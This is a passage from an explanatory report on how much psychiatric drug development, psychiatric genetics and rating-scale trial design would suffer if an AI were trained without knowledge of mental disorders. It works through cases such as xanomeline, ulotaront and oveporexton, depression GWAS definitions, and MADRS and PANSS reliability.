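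A restricted AI could plausibly have proposed trospium, but it would have had no reason to revive xanomeline, a failed Alzheimer's drug that made people vomit. Opaque labels for symptoms would have helped only a little. Connecting a falling count of one code to schizophrenia required knowing that the code stood for hallucinations and that people with schizophrenia also have them. Even a purely statistical search for shared codes would have been difficult, because Alzheimer's and schizophrenia trials record symptoms on different scales.

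Now that the target is public, other companies can build on it. MapLight Therapeutics is developing a drug that pairs a different muscarinic activator with a blocker that acts outside the brain. Psychiatric Times' *January 2026 in Review* (2026) reports that the FDA has put the drug on a fast track for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease. A restricted AI would be most useful in this sort of project. However, a public target doesn't guarantee success. Emraclidine, which acts on only one of the two main receptors that xanomeline activates, failed in two phase 2 trials in schizophrenia in 2024.

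### A drug that came from watching mice

The company Sunovion found ulotaront without choosing a target. It wanted a drug that made mice behave as they do on antipsychotics but did not block D2 or the serotonin receptor that newer antipsychotics also block. It used SmartCube, an automated system that records the behavior of mice after a dose and uses machine learning to compare it with the behavior that known psychiatric drugs produce. *Unlocking the secrets of trace amine-associated receptor 1 agonists* explains that this approach is appealing because many genes contribute to most psychiatric disorders, so a project aimed at a single target can easily pick the wrong one.

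Ulotaront's pattern was mostly that of an antipsychotic, with traces of an anti-anxiety drug and an antidepressant. Researchers established only afterward that it acts on TAAR1 and a serotonin receptor. To check whether TAAR1 mattered, they gave the drug to mice without that receptor. *TAAR1 dependent and independent actions of the potential antipsychotic* reports that in these mice, ulotaront no longer reversed a disturbance of the startle reflex that resembles one in schizophrenia, but it still reduced the hyperactivity used in a second test.

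This method would still be possible under the middle exclusion, because the software only has to detect that a mouse resembles a mouse on drug class A, without any information about what class A treats. However, people with clinical knowledge assembled the classes, and this kind of search favors drugs that resemble the ones psychiatrists already have. The wide exclusion would also remove the mouse data.

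Developers also chose ulotaront's dose without using symptoms. In healthy men, 50 mg strongly suppressed REM sleep, the stage when most vivid dreaming occurs, showing that the drug was active in the brain. Trials in patients then measured change on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), the usual rating scale for schizophrenia. The figures below, from *Trajectory of efficacy and safety across ulotaront dose levels in schizophrenia* (Hsu, Hung and colleagues, 2025), are average falls in the score, so larger numbers mean more improvement.

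| Trial | Patients | Placebo | Ulotaront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2, 4 weeks | 245 | 9.7 | 17.2 (50 or 75 mg) |
| DIAMOND 1, phase 3, 6 weeks | 435 | 19.3 | 16.9 (50 mg), 19.6 (75 mg) |
| DIAMOND 2, phase 3, 6 weeks | 464 | 14.3 | 16.4 (75 mg), 18.1 (100 mg) |

In July 2023 the companies behind ulotaront announced that both phase 3 trials had missed their primary endpoint (*Schizophrenia management*). Hsu and colleagues nevertheless mark the 100 mg result in one of them, DIAMOND 2, as statistically significant. This may be because the result is significant on its own but not after a correction for testing two doses. When Hsu and colleagues pooled the three trials, the estimated effect at 100 mg was 0.23 standard deviations, about half the 0.45 in the phase 2 trial.

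Patients on ulotaront improved by a similar amount in all three trials. Improvement in the placebo groups varied much more, from 9.7 points to 19.3. *Pharmacological Treatment of Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia* mentions the large placebo effect and the difficulty of running trials during the COVID-19 pandemic as suggested reasons for the failure. So the drug found using mice is certainly not a strong one, but it isn't clear whether it is ineffective or has a weak effect that the trials could not distinguish from placebo.

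### Narcolepsy, where the cause is known

People with narcolepsy type 1 fall asleep during the day and have cataplexy, sudden muscle weakness that laughter or strong emotion can trigger. The FDA (2026) estimates that the disorder affects 1 in 2,000 people in the United States. It results from the loss of the brain cells that make orexin, a chemical messenger that regulates wakefulness, sleep and muscle tone. Even without a theory of the mind, this cause suggests treating the disorder with a molecule that activates the orexin receptor in orexin's place.

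Progress can also be measured physically. In the Maintenance of Wakefulness Test, a person sits in a quiet, dim room and tries to stay awake while an EEG shows when sleep begins. Staying awake for 20 minutes or more is normal.

The main early obstacle was toxicity. Takeda's first oral drug of this type, TAK-994, kept patients awake but injured some people's livers, and the company stopped the trials in 2021. Its successor, oveporexton, had good results in phase 2 and then in two 12-week phase 3 trials with 273 participants in total. *Oveporexton Improves Wakefulness and Cataplexy in Narcolepsy Type 1* (Grossi, 2026) reports that participants on 2 mg twice a day stayed awake 17.6 minutes longer than before in one phase 3 trial and 19.8 minutes longer in the other. On placebo, the time fell by 0.4 and 0.8 minutes. The FDA approved oveporexton on August 5, 2026, as the first drug that activates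 orexin receptors. A second drug of this type, Alkermes's alixorexton, has had positive results in a phase 2 trial with 92 participants.

Knowing the cause seems to have helped. Oveporexton improved scores on a sleepiness questionnaire by up to 9.8 points more than placebo, compared with up to 3.1 for Wakix, an older drug that works differently, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's narcolepsy nod opens orexin doors*. The figures come from separate trials, so the comparison is rough.

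The physical endpoint was also less vulnerable to participants' expectations. More than half the participants on oveporexton had temporary insomnia or needed to urinate more often, and many felt the benefit quickly, so some could probably guess that they were not on placebo. Believing in the drug may lead a person to report feeling better, but it is less likely to keep them awake for an extra 17 minutes. In the placebo groups, the median number of cataplexy attacks fell by 28 percent in one trial and 39 percent in the other, although wakefulness did not improve. Part of that fall may be chance, because the trials admitted only people with at least four attacks a week, and some will have joined during an unusually bad period.

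Orexin is therefore the best case for a restricted AI, but researchers still used knowledge of behavior. In 1999, one group traced narcolepsy in dogs to a faulty orexin receptor. Another group watched night-time video of mice that could not make orexin and saw them abruptly stop moving. The wide exclusion would remove both papers. Psychiatric manuals also list narcolepsy, so a filter based on them would remove the diagnosis under the middle exclusion. Trial researchers also asked patients about sleepiness, hallucinations while falling asleep or waking, and disrupted sleep at night, because a drug that kept patients awake but left their other symptoms untreated would have been less useful to them.

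Developers can follow the orexin route only when a disorder's physical cause is known, which is true of few psychiatric disorders. In depression, for example, nobody has found a missing cell type or a test that shows when the depression has gone.

### How often psychiatric drugs succeed

The usual estimate multiplies the chances of passing each stage:

likelihood of approval = P(phase 1) × P(phase 2) × P(phase 3) × P(regulator approves).

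Zhu cites an industry analysis that applied this formula to 7,455 drug programs from 2006 to 2015. A psychiatric drug entering phase 1 had a 6.2 percent chance of approval, compared with 9.6 percent for all drugs. In phase 2, where most drugs fail, 24 percent of psychiatric drugs advanced, compared with 30.7 percent of all drugs. Psychiatry had the lowest phase 2 rate of the 14 disease areas. Only cancer drugs had a lower chance of approval overall.

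The next edition of the analysis, for 2011 to 2020, put psychiatry at 7.3 percent and all drugs at 7.9 percent. The gap had nearly closed, mainly because the figure for all drugs had fallen.

In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) used a different method on data from 2000 to 2015. They followed each drug from one phase to the next and filled in trials that seemed to be missing from the records. They estimated that 15.0 percent of CNS drugs won approval, compared with 13.8 percent of all drugs. This doesn't show that psychiatry does well, because the CNS group includes neurology and the many failed cancer drugs pull down the overall average, which was 20.9 percent without cancer. Still, on any of these estimates, psychiatric drug development is difficult but sometimes succeeds.

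### How well animal behavior predicts

A behavioral test can be valid because it resembles a human symptom, because it has the same cause, or because it responds to the drugs that help patients. Psychiatric tests rely mostly on drug response. In the forced swim test, antidepressants make mice struggle for longer within hours or days, while patients usually wait weeks to feel better. The test can identify drugs similar to existing antidepressants, but that is weak evidence that a mouse floating in water is in a state like depression.

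Tests calibrated on old drugs can miss new ones. Many antipsychotics reduce the hyperactivity that amphetamine causes in rats, because amphetamine releases dopamine and antipsychotics block it. Ulotaront had no effect in that test, although it reduced the hyperactivity caused by another drug, PCP. A company that screened only with amphetamine would have rejected ulotaront.

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, examined the outcomes of treatments at least ten years after their first animal experiment. Of 281 treatments across medicine, 50 percent reached a human study and 5 percent received approval. Of 16 for mental disorders, half reached a human study and none received approval.

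Zero looks damning, but 16 is a small number. If each treatment had the average 5 percent chance, the probability of no approvals would be

0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44.

An ordinary field would therefore produce the same result almost half the time, so the finding is weak evidence about whether psychiatry is worse than the rest of medicine.

*Translatability score revisited* (Wendler and Wehling, 2017) provides better evidence, drawn from the FDA's reviews of 113 drugs approved from 2012 to 2016. Companies had used many animal models for psychiatric drugs, but the results matched the human findings less often than in any other area compared. Only about 4 percent of the drugs were psychiatric, so this evidence also comes from just a few cases. The sample also leaves out drugs that worked in animals and then failed in people, and including them would probably make the record look worse.

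### Is knowledge with this record cheap to lose?

A developer might conclude that teaching an AI psychiatry would add little. If animal tests predict badly and most drugs fail anyway, an AI that never learned psychiatry might do about as well.

The low success rate does limit the loss. At 6.2 percent, 1,000 psychiatric programs lead to 62 approvals, so an AI that lost all ability in the area could cost at most those 62, compared with 96 in a field with the average rate. But the actual loss depends on the difference between two rates,

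approvals lost = 1,000 × (rate with the knowledge − rate without it),

and nobody has measured the second. A field can fail 94 percent of the time and still depend on its knowledge for most of the remaining 6 percent. Chlorpromazine and xanomeline suggest that some of psychiatry's most important successes did.

The objection is strongest against animal behavior, which only the wide exclusion removes. Wendler and Wehling reached a similar judgment when they adapted their scoring system, which predicts whether a drug project will succeed, to each area of medicine. For psychiatry, they cut the weight of animal disease models from 3 percent to 1. They doubled the weight of earlier drugs with human data from 13 percent to 26, and did the same for clinical trials. These weights are their opinion, not a measurement. If they are right, developers need more evidence from patients where animals are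 poor guides, and the middle exclusion removes much of that evidence.

Some drugs fail because of the choice of target. BHV-7000, which acts on potassium channels in nerve cells, did not reduce depressive symptoms more than placebo in a phase 2 trial that Biohaven reported in January 2026, though its chemistry may have been sound. Zhu thinks drugs built to bind one target tightly may do little in disorders that involve whole networks of brain cells. A restricted AI would be well suited to making such drugs.

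Others come from enrolling the wrong patients. Many people with schizophrenia have trouble with memory and attention, and no approved drug treats this. Zhu describes a review of 87 trials of treatments for these problems, of which only 10 required patients to show a cognitive deficit on an objective test. The rest could enroll people who had little to improve. Such patients dilute the average effect, as patients who skip their tablets do, but an AI would need to know what a cognitive deficit is to recognize this problem.

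In *Increasing psychopharmacology clinical trial success rates with digital measures and biomarkers*, Reiter, Nickels and colleagues (2024) make a broader complaint about diagnosis. Patients can meet the criteria for major depression with more than 1,000 different combinations of symptoms. Agreement on the diagnosis between two clinicians assessing the same person is only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A drug that works well for one kind of depression could easily fail in such a mixed group. The main rating scales also have reliability problems.

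The restricted AI might find better categories in the biology because it never learned psychiatry's unreliable ones, but researchers would still have to check any biomarker it proposed against symptoms that patients care about, such as hearing voices. Biomarkers do seem to help in drug development. Wong and colleagues found that drugs had a 10.3 percent chance of approval when trials used biomarkers to select patients, compared with 5.5 percent otherwise. But most of those trials were in cancer, where a biomarker can identify the mutation that drives a tumor. Reiter and colleagues, most of whom work for the health technology company Verily, are optimistic about measuring behavior with phones and wearable sensors, but they accept that such measures may be very difficult or impossible to develop for many important symptoms.

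The failures therefore show that knowledge of mental disorders is incomplete and that companies often use it badly, but not that a developer would do better without it. People who understand what a poor diagnosis was meant to describe can improve it.

### What AI has contributed so far

Existing AI-designed psychiatric drugs follow the division of labor in the table above. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, entered human trials in 2020 and was among the first molecules designed with AI to do so. Its developers, Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, chose a well-known serotonin receptor as the target, and the software helped them find a compound for it unusually fast. The fast design did not remove the later risks, and the developers dropped the drug after phase 1.

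AI has also helped companies find new uses for old drugs. BioXcel says its software identified dexmedetomidine, a sedative used in intensive care, as a treatment for agitation in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The FDA approved it for that use in 2022. This success relied on knowing what agitation is and which patients have it.

More recent work uses software to choose patients and endpoints. Alto Neuroscience analyzes EEG recordings, cognitive tests and data from wearable devices to predict who will respond to a drug. In January, the company reported that an EEG measure called theta-ITC distinguished 155 people with schizophrenia from 272 healthy people and was associated with their cognitive performance (Alto Neuroscience, 2026). Theta-ITC reflects how consistently certain slow brain waves line up after repeated stimuli.

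Alto Neuroscience used theta-ITC, an EEG measure, as the main outcome in a trial of ALTO-101, a drug for cognitive problems in schizophrenia. The company later announced that the drug had missed both its EEG and its cognitive endpoints. Among 83 participants, the effect on theta-ITC was 0.34 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Alto does not plan to develop the drug further for this condition on its own.

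An EEG is a physical measurement, so a restricted AI could analyze one. It could have found theta-ITC if someone had supplied the diagnoses and cognitive scores as opaque labels. Deciding what to do after a near miss is harder. The effect was larger, at 0.44 standard deviations, in a subgroup of 59 participants with greater cognitive impairment, which Alto had specified in advance. The difference may be due to chance, or the trial may have had the problem Zhu describes, of testing a drug on people with little to improve. To find out, researchers would have to decide which impairments to look for and how severe they should be.

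## Can psychiatric genetics be done without the diagnoses?

The value of a result in psychiatric genetics depends on how someone decided who had the disorder. Genetics may still seem to be the part of psychiatry that a restricted AI could do best, because most of the data are DNA and the diagnosis enters the calculation only as a number, which the AI could use without knowing what it stands for.

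### How the method works

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) searches the genome for variants that are more common in people who have a phenotype, meaning the trait or diagnosis of interest. It has five main steps:

1. Researchers sort participants into cases, who have the phenotype, and controls, who do not.
2. They determine which variants each person carries at millions of positions where people commonly differ.
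3. At each position, they test whether one variant is more common in cases. They adjust for ancestry, because populations differ at many positions for reasons unrelated to the disorder.
4. They keep only results with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. A GWAS amounts to about a million independent tests, and this is the usual threshold of 0.05 divided by a million.
5. They group neighboring results into regions called loci, then look for the responsible genes and the cells in which those genes are active.

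Only the first step requires knowledge of the mind. *UKBiobank depression GWAS summary stats* (Cai, 2020) provides results for several definitions of depression, all of which code cases as 1 and controls as 0. Renaming depression "phenotype 12" would not change any of the numbers. An AI under the middle exclusion could therefore run the whole analysis once it had the codes.

### Five definitions of depression

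Cai, Revez and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal phenotyping yields genome-wide association signals of low specificity for major depression*, compared five ways to define depression in the UK Biobank, a health study of half a million British adults. The loosest counted anyone who had ever seen a doctor about nerves, anxiety, tension or depression. The strictest used an online questionnaire to apply the psychiatric criteria for major depression, asking about symptoms, how long they lasted and whether they disrupted the person's life.

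For each definition, Cai and colleagues estimated heritability, here the share of the variation in people's underlying risk that common genetic variants explain.

| Who counted as depressed | Heritability |
|---|---|
| People who told a nurse they had had depression | 11% |
| People who had seen a psychiatrist about nerves, anxiety, tension or depression | 13% |
| People who had seen a general practitioner about the same problems | 14% |
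| People who met the full criteria on the questionnaire | 26% |
| People who met the full criteria and had repeated episodes | 32% |

Cai and colleagues ran simulations in which everyone has some degree of risk and only people above a cutoff become ill. Heritability fell when they labeled healthy people, or people with a different disorder, as cases. Lowering the cutoff added milder cases but did not reduce heritability, which suggests that brief questions don't lower heritability just by letting in milder cases.

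Some participants had sought help but reported neither of the core symptoms of depression, which are low mood and loss of interest lasting at least two weeks. They did not meet the criteria for major depression, so Cai and colleagues could use them to check what the loose definition was picking up. The check relies on the genetic correlation between two conditions,

r = cov(g₁, g₂) / √(var(g₁) × var(g₂)),

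where g₁ and g₂ are the genetic contributions to each. It is 1 if the same variants influence both conditions in the same way and 0 if their genetic influences are unrelated. Its square is roughly the share of the genetic influence on one condition that the other accounts for.

The loose and strict definitions of depression had a genetic correlation of 0.81, so they shared about 66 percent of their genetic influence. The loose definition shared more, about 70 percent, with help-seekers who had no core symptoms, partly because those people also counted as cases under the loose definition. Strictly defined depression shared only 34 percent with the same group.

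The individual loci were also not specific to depression. The help-seeking definitions produced 27 loci, of which 10 had a detectable effect on strictly defined depression. All 10 also affected schizophrenia, smoking and neuroticism, a personality trait that involves frequent worry and low mood. The other 17 may affect strictly defined depression too, because that sample was much smaller and effects were harder to detect. Its size also prevented Cai and colleagues from testing whether loci from the strict definition are more specific.

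None of the five definitions used a clinician's interview, the standard way to diagnose depression, so even the strict one contains errors. But a different kind of study, described in *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder* (Flint, 2023), supports the same conclusion. In an analysis of 10,148 twins, a combination of questionnaires on mood and neuroticism missed around 65 percent of the genetic risk for major depression as diagnosed by interview.

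### The cost of wrong labels

Suppose a variant has frequency f₁ in people with a disorder and f₀ in people without it. If a fraction *p* of the labeled cases and *q* of the labeled controls truly have the disorder, the study observes

frequency in labeled cases = *p*f₁ + (1 − *p*)f₀

frequency in labeled controls = *q*f₁ + (1 − *q*)f₀

difference = (*p* − *q*)(f₁ − f₀).

The errors therefore multiply the true difference by *p* − *q*, and the number of people needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(*p* − *q*)². With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1, *p* − *q* is 0.5. A variant with a frequency of 32 percent in people with the disorder and 30 percent in everyone else would appear at 31.2 and 30.2 percent, and the study would need about four times as many people to detect it.

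Real labels can be worse than this. Flint estimates that more than half of the people classed as depressed by a single question do not have major depression. He also cites a comparison of health-record codes with primary care doctors' diagnoses, in which the codes identified 77 percent of patients with depression and correctly excluded 76 percent of those without it. If 15 percent of a population has depression, these rates give a *p* of about 0.36 and a *q* of about 0.05, and a study would need about ten times as many people.

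All this assumes that mislabeling is random, meaning that the mislabeled cases are genetically like anyone else without the disorder. A large enough sample can then make up for the errors. But Cai and colleagues found systematic mislabeling, where the mislabeled cases tend to have something else in common.

Suppose 40 percent of the cases labeled as depression are actually anxiety disorders, and a variant affects only anxiety. Its frequency is 32 percent in people with anxiety and 30 percent in everyone else, including people with depression. Its frequency will then be 30.8 percent in the labeled cases and 30 percent in controls, even though it has no effect on depression. A larger sample makes this false association more statistically significant.

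Better diagnoses can sometimes make up for a smaller sample. *Multiple measures of depression to enhance validity of major depressive disorder* describes the CONVERGE study, which enrolled 5,303 Chinese women with recurrent major depression diagnosed by health professionals. CONVERGE was the first GWAS of depression to find loci and replicate them in a separate sample, while an earlier study with 9,240 cases had found none. The diagnoses may not be the only reason, because CONVERGE participants also shared the same sex and ancestry, and the earlier study had used psychiatric criteria too.

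### Could an AI choose the better definition?

If a dataset contains several definitions of a disorder, an AI could compare them without knowing what they mean, but the result would depend on what it compared.

An AI trained without psychiatry might choose the definition of depression that produces the most loci, a choice that has also appealed to human researchers. *Genome-wide association study of depression phenotypes in UK Biobank identifies variants in excitatory synaptic pathways* reported 14 independent associations for the broadest definition and one for the strictest, which was based on hospital records. But the broadest definition also had the most participants, which may explain part of the difference.

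Researchers can also test how well genetic scores based on each definition predict depression in new people. Cai and colleagues did this with polygenic scores, which add up the effects of a person's variants. The loose definition performed best when they used all the data, although its predictions were poor. Given one person with depression and one without, the score would be higher in the person with depression 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When every definition had the same number of participants, the strict one performed best, at 52 percent.

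A system that relied on biology might choose the definition whose genetic signal is concentrated in genes active in the brain, which would also be the loose one. Loosely defined depression had such a signal, as did the people without core symptoms, but strictly defined depression did not.

Choosing the most heritable definition of depression would have led to the strict one. An AI could learn to use heritability this way, but only to choose among definitions that people already know are meant to capture depression. Height is far more heritable than depression, so a search for the most heritable phenotype could easily end up with something unrelated to mental health.

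### What the latest studies found

*Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations implicating cell types* (2025), by the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, combined data on depression from 29 countries. O'Connell and colleagues (2025) did similar work on bipolar disorder, and Trubetskoy and colleagues (2022) on schizophrenia.

| Disorder | Cases | Loci | Cases per locus |
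|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 688,808 | 635 | 1,085 |
| Bipolar disorder | 158,036 | 298 | 530 |
| Schizophrenia | 76,755 | 287 | 267 |

Finding each genetic locus took about four times as many cases for depression as for schizophrenia. Schizophrenia is rarer and more heritable, so each case provides more information. Its diagnosis also seems to mean much the same thing in different places. *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (Grotzinger, Werme and colleagues, 2025) cites a genetic correlation of 0.95 between separate groups of people with schizophrenia, compared with 0.76 for depression. An AI that received only diagnostic codes could therefore rely on them more for schizophrenia than for depression.

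The depression study contains the best evidence for brief definitions. Only 4 percent of its effective sample came from clinical assessments or interviews. Health records supplied 54 percent, self-reported diagnoses 27 percent and questionnaires 14 percent. The consortium tested whether each locus had the same effect under all four approaches and found a difference at only one of 570.

This is reassuring about the loci the study found, but it does not contradict Cai and colleagues. A locus can have the same effect under every definition of depression because it influences neuroticism, which is common in all the groups. The test also provides little evidence about loci specific to strict depression, because a sample with so few interviewed patients might have missed them.

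Grotzinger and colleagues analyzed 14 disorders together, with 1,056,201 cases. They found that five groups explain about 66 percent of the genetic variation in an average disorder:

- compulsive disorders, including anorexia
- schizophrenia and bipolar disorder
- autism and ADHD
- depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)
- substance use disorders.

The analysis linked 238 loci to at least one group of disorders. Repeating it without brief self-reports produced similar groups and loci. Poor definitions therefore seem to affect the broad relationships between disorders less than they affect the search for what is specific to depression.

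A restricted AI could have found the same five groups from 14 unnamed codes. It might even have had an advantage, because it would have had no prior expectation that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are separate. But it would have had trouble with several other parts of this research.

One task in psychiatric genetics is deciding which data belong together. Before the consortium could pool its depression studies, someone had to judge that a diagnostic code, a questionnaire and a person's own report all described the same disorder.

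Unexpected results can also depend on which patients a study enrolled. Grotzinger and colleagues found a genetic correlation between depression and schizophrenia of 0.45 in people of East Asian ancestry and 0.22 in people of European ancestry. The correlations differed because one East Asian study had enrolled people with severe, recurrent depression. An AI working from codes might instead conclude that ancestry changes the relationship between the disorders.

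Researchers also need symptoms to divide a diagnosis into more useful parts. *Genomic dimensions deconstruct the clinical heterogeneity of bipolar disorder* analyzes ten clinical subtypes alongside other psychiatric traits. Bipolar disorder with psychosis grouped with schizophrenia, while bipolar disorder with panic or suicide attempts was closer to depression and anxiety. An AI could do the grouping, but only after someone had recognized that panic and psychosis were worth recording separately.

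### Links to the rest of the body

Psychiatric disorders also share genetic influences with physical traits. Grotzinger and colleagues found that loci for the group containing depression were associated with chronic pain and high blood pressure in patients' medical records. The group containing autism and ADHD had a genetic correlation of 0.26 with childhood body mass index. *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders* extends this work to 11 immune diseases.

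These correlations have several possible explanations. A gene may act in both the brain and another organ, or one condition may lead to the other. Doctors may also confuse the two conditions. Finally, if people with one trait tend to have children with people who have another, the children inherit variants for both, and the traits become genetically correlated even if no gene affects both. An AI that knew nothing about social life would probably overlook this effect of partner choice.

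Genes can affect physical disease through behavior, such as smoking. In 2008, three research groups reported that variants near the genes for nicotine receptors were more common in people with lung cancer. They disagreed about whether the variants acted directly on the lungs or made people smoke more. Later research mostly supported the effect on smoking, because the variants made little difference to cancer risk in people who had never smoked. An AI could investigate this if it had data on how many cigarettes people smoked. The wide exclusion would remove that data, and the AI might then recommend a drug that acts on nicotine receptors in the lungs.

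The AI would keep much of the genetics of heart disease, because it concerns cholesterol, blood pressure and blood vessels, but it would lose some of the less direct influences. For example, Bentley, Brown and colleagues (2025) found new loci for blood fats by allowing the effects of genetic variants to depend on psychosocial factors (*Multi-ancestry genome-wide association analyses incorporating SNP-by-psychosocial interactions identify novel loci*).

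Studying whether depression contributes to heart disease would also be harder. If it does, variants that increase the risk of depression should also increase the risk of heart disease. But many variants found using loose definitions of depression also affect smoking, which damages the heart. With opaque labels, the AI could calculate the association, but it would have no particular reason to suspect that smoking explained it.

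For body weight, the wide exclusion causes the main loss. Many genes that influence weight are active in the brain. People with certain rare variants in one of them, MC4R, are unusually hungry from childhood. Without records of hunger or food intake, an AI could connect MC4R to weight but might look for the cause in how the body burns or stores fat.

### Choosing drug targets

Genetic evidence can help companies choose which proteins their drugs should act on. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, compiled 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease. They counted a pair as genetically supported if studies had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait. They then calculated

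relative success = P(success with genetic support) / P(success without it),

where success means going from phase 1 to the market. The ratio was 2.6. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* also found that trials which stopped early were less likely to have genetic support.

The ratio was above 2 in 11 of 17 disease areas and above 3 in four: blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases. Psychiatry was not among those four, and there is reason to expect genetic support to help less there. It made less difference in areas where drugs with the same target treat many different conditions. Minikel and colleagues think this is because such drugs often relieve symptoms without changing the disease. Their examples include the serotonin transporter, the target of many antidepressants.

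Still, psychiatric genetics points to targets that matter in treatment. In the consortium's depression study, the associations were concentrated among the targets of existing antidepressants and antipsychotics, and the strongest gene-based result was for the D2 dopamine receptor. A restricted AI could therefore have learned from an unnamed code, but not from chemistry alone, that D2 was worth investigating. It would need more than the code to decide whether to activate or block the receptor, and in which patients.

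Poor definitions affect this use of genetics too. Minikel and colleagues found that their results depended on how closely the genetic trait had to match the disease. If a GWAS defines depression to include everyone who has seen a doctor about nerves, an AI may count its loci as support for a depression drug when they mainly influence neuroticism. Flint expects treatments based on such loci to affect neuroticism as well. That could be useful, since some antidepressants also treat anxiety, but the company would need to know which effect to test for when it designed the trial.

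It is too early to judge how well new psychiatric drug targets found through genetics perform. Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 13 years between a genetic discovery and the first trial of a drug based on it, and 21 years between the discovery and approval. CONVERGE reported its loci for depression in 2015, so at that pace drugs based on them would enter trials around 2028.

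## Can a trial be designed and read when its endpoint is a rating scale?

In a psychiatric drug trial, a diagnosis determines who can take part, and a rating scale usually determines whether the drug worked. A restricted AI that received the scores as plain numbers could do most of the statistics, but it would have more trouble designing the trial and noticing when the scores were misleading.

### How the scales work

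The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale is one of two scales that the FDA accepts as the main endpoint in trials for major depression, according to Reiter and colleagues. The usual version has 17 items and a total between 0 and 52. Nine items, such as guilt and suicidal thoughts, have a maximum of 4. The other eight, which include weight loss and three kinds of insomnia, have a maximum of 2. A trained interviewer asks about the past week and scores each item against written descriptions. On the item for depressed mood, patients score 1 if they mention it only when asked, 2 if they bring it up themselves, and 3 if their face, posture or voice shows it.

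The other scale is the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which has ten items, each scored from 0 to 6, for a maximum total of 60. Its developers selected the items from a longer scale, largely because they changed most when patients took antidepressants. Like the forced swim test, the MADRS therefore partly reflects the drugs that existed at the time. Trials often add an interview guide with scripted questions so that all interviewers ask about the same things. *The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed trial interviews that used such a guide and lasted about 40 minutes each.

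The PANSS, the schizophrenia scale used in the ulotaront trials, has 30 items scored from 1 to 7. Seven cover positive symptoms, such as delusions and hallucinations, and seven cover negative symptoms, such as blunted emotion and social withdrawal. The other 16 cover general problems such as anxiety and poor attention. Interviewers base the scores on the patient interview and on reports from relatives or hospital staff.

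The PANSS scores each of its 30 items from 1, which means the symptom is absent, so a person with no symptoms has a total of 30. That 30 has to be subtracted from the starting score when calculating percentage improvement. If a patient's score falls from 90 to 70, the improvement is 20/(90 − 30), or 33 percent, rather than 20/90, or 22 percent. A developer could easily tell an AI about this, but someone has to remember to do so. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2026) gave a language model the instructions for a similar psychosis scale, but had to add what a score of 1 meant because the instructions never explained it.

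### Reliability and the size of a trial

The reliability of a scale is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between patients rather than measurement error. Researchers often estimate it with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no better than chance. *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, in which experts used the MADRS to rate simulated patients, reports an ICC of 0.90 for the total score. The ICC for single items ranged from 0.63 for inner tension to 0.98 for lassitude (difficulty getting started on things). These figures are uncertain because the number of virtual patients was small.

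Poor reliability makes a trial more expensive. Let *d* be the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The number of patients needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. When Cipriani and colleagues combined 522 antidepressant trials in 2018, the average effect was 0.30. Detecting an effect of that size requires about 175 patients per group.

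Random rating errors leave the average difference unchanged but spread the scores out, so *d* shrinks in proportion to the square root of reliability. Suppose that *d* is 0.30 when reliability is 0.9. If careless interviewing lowers reliability to 0.6, the effect becomes

d = 0.30 × √(0.6 / 0.9) ≈ 0.245,

and the trial needs about 261 patients per group. A company that still enrolled 175 would have only about a 63 percent chance of detecting the same drug effect.

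A restricted AI could do this arithmetic. It could also find that raters disagreed most about item 3 if it had repeated ratings of the same patients. But it could not write a better question about inner tension, and the formula would not help with errors that all shift scores in the same direction.

### How much improvement matters

A scale can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what it is supposed to measure. Raters could agree perfectly on a depression score that mostly reflected physical illness. A trial can also detect a difference too small for patients to notice. With 10,000 patients per group, the formula gives a detectable *d* of about 0.04. If the standard deviation is 10 points, that is less than half a point on the MADRS.

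To find out how large a change must be to matter, researchers compare scores with an overall judgment of whether the patient is better. Clinicians tend to judge a patient unchanged when the Hamilton score falls by up to about 3 points, and minimally improved when it falls by about 7. Antidepressants beat placebo by only about 2 points on average, and critics have argued from these figures that most patients would not notice the benefit.

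The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because 7 points is a change in one person and 2 points is a difference between two averages. If the drug gave a quarter of patients 8 extra points of improvement and the rest none, the average difference would also be 2. An AI could check whether the spread of scores fitted that pattern. To decide whether the benefit was worth the side effects, it would need to know what the points meant in a patient's life.

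### What a total can hide

Two patients can have the same total and very different illnesses. Both of these invented patients score 24 on the MADRS.

| Item | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent sadness | 2 | 4 |
| Reported sadness | 2 | 4 |
| Inner tension | 4 | 1 |
| Reduced sleep | 5 | 0 |
| Reduced appetite | 4 | 0 |
| Concentration difficulties | 3 | 2 |
| Lassitude | 3 | 3 |
| Inability to feel | 1 | 4 |
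| Pessimistic thoughts | 0 | 3 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **24** | **24** |

Suppose a sedating drug improves sleep by 4 points and tension and appetite by 2 each. Patient A's total falls from 24 to 16, although A is as sad as before. Patient B's total can fall by only 1 point. The same drug could therefore succeed or fail depending on which kind of patient enrolled. The Hamilton scale is even more vulnerable to this problem, because its three insomnia items are worth up to 6 points, three times an antidepressant's average advantage over placebo.

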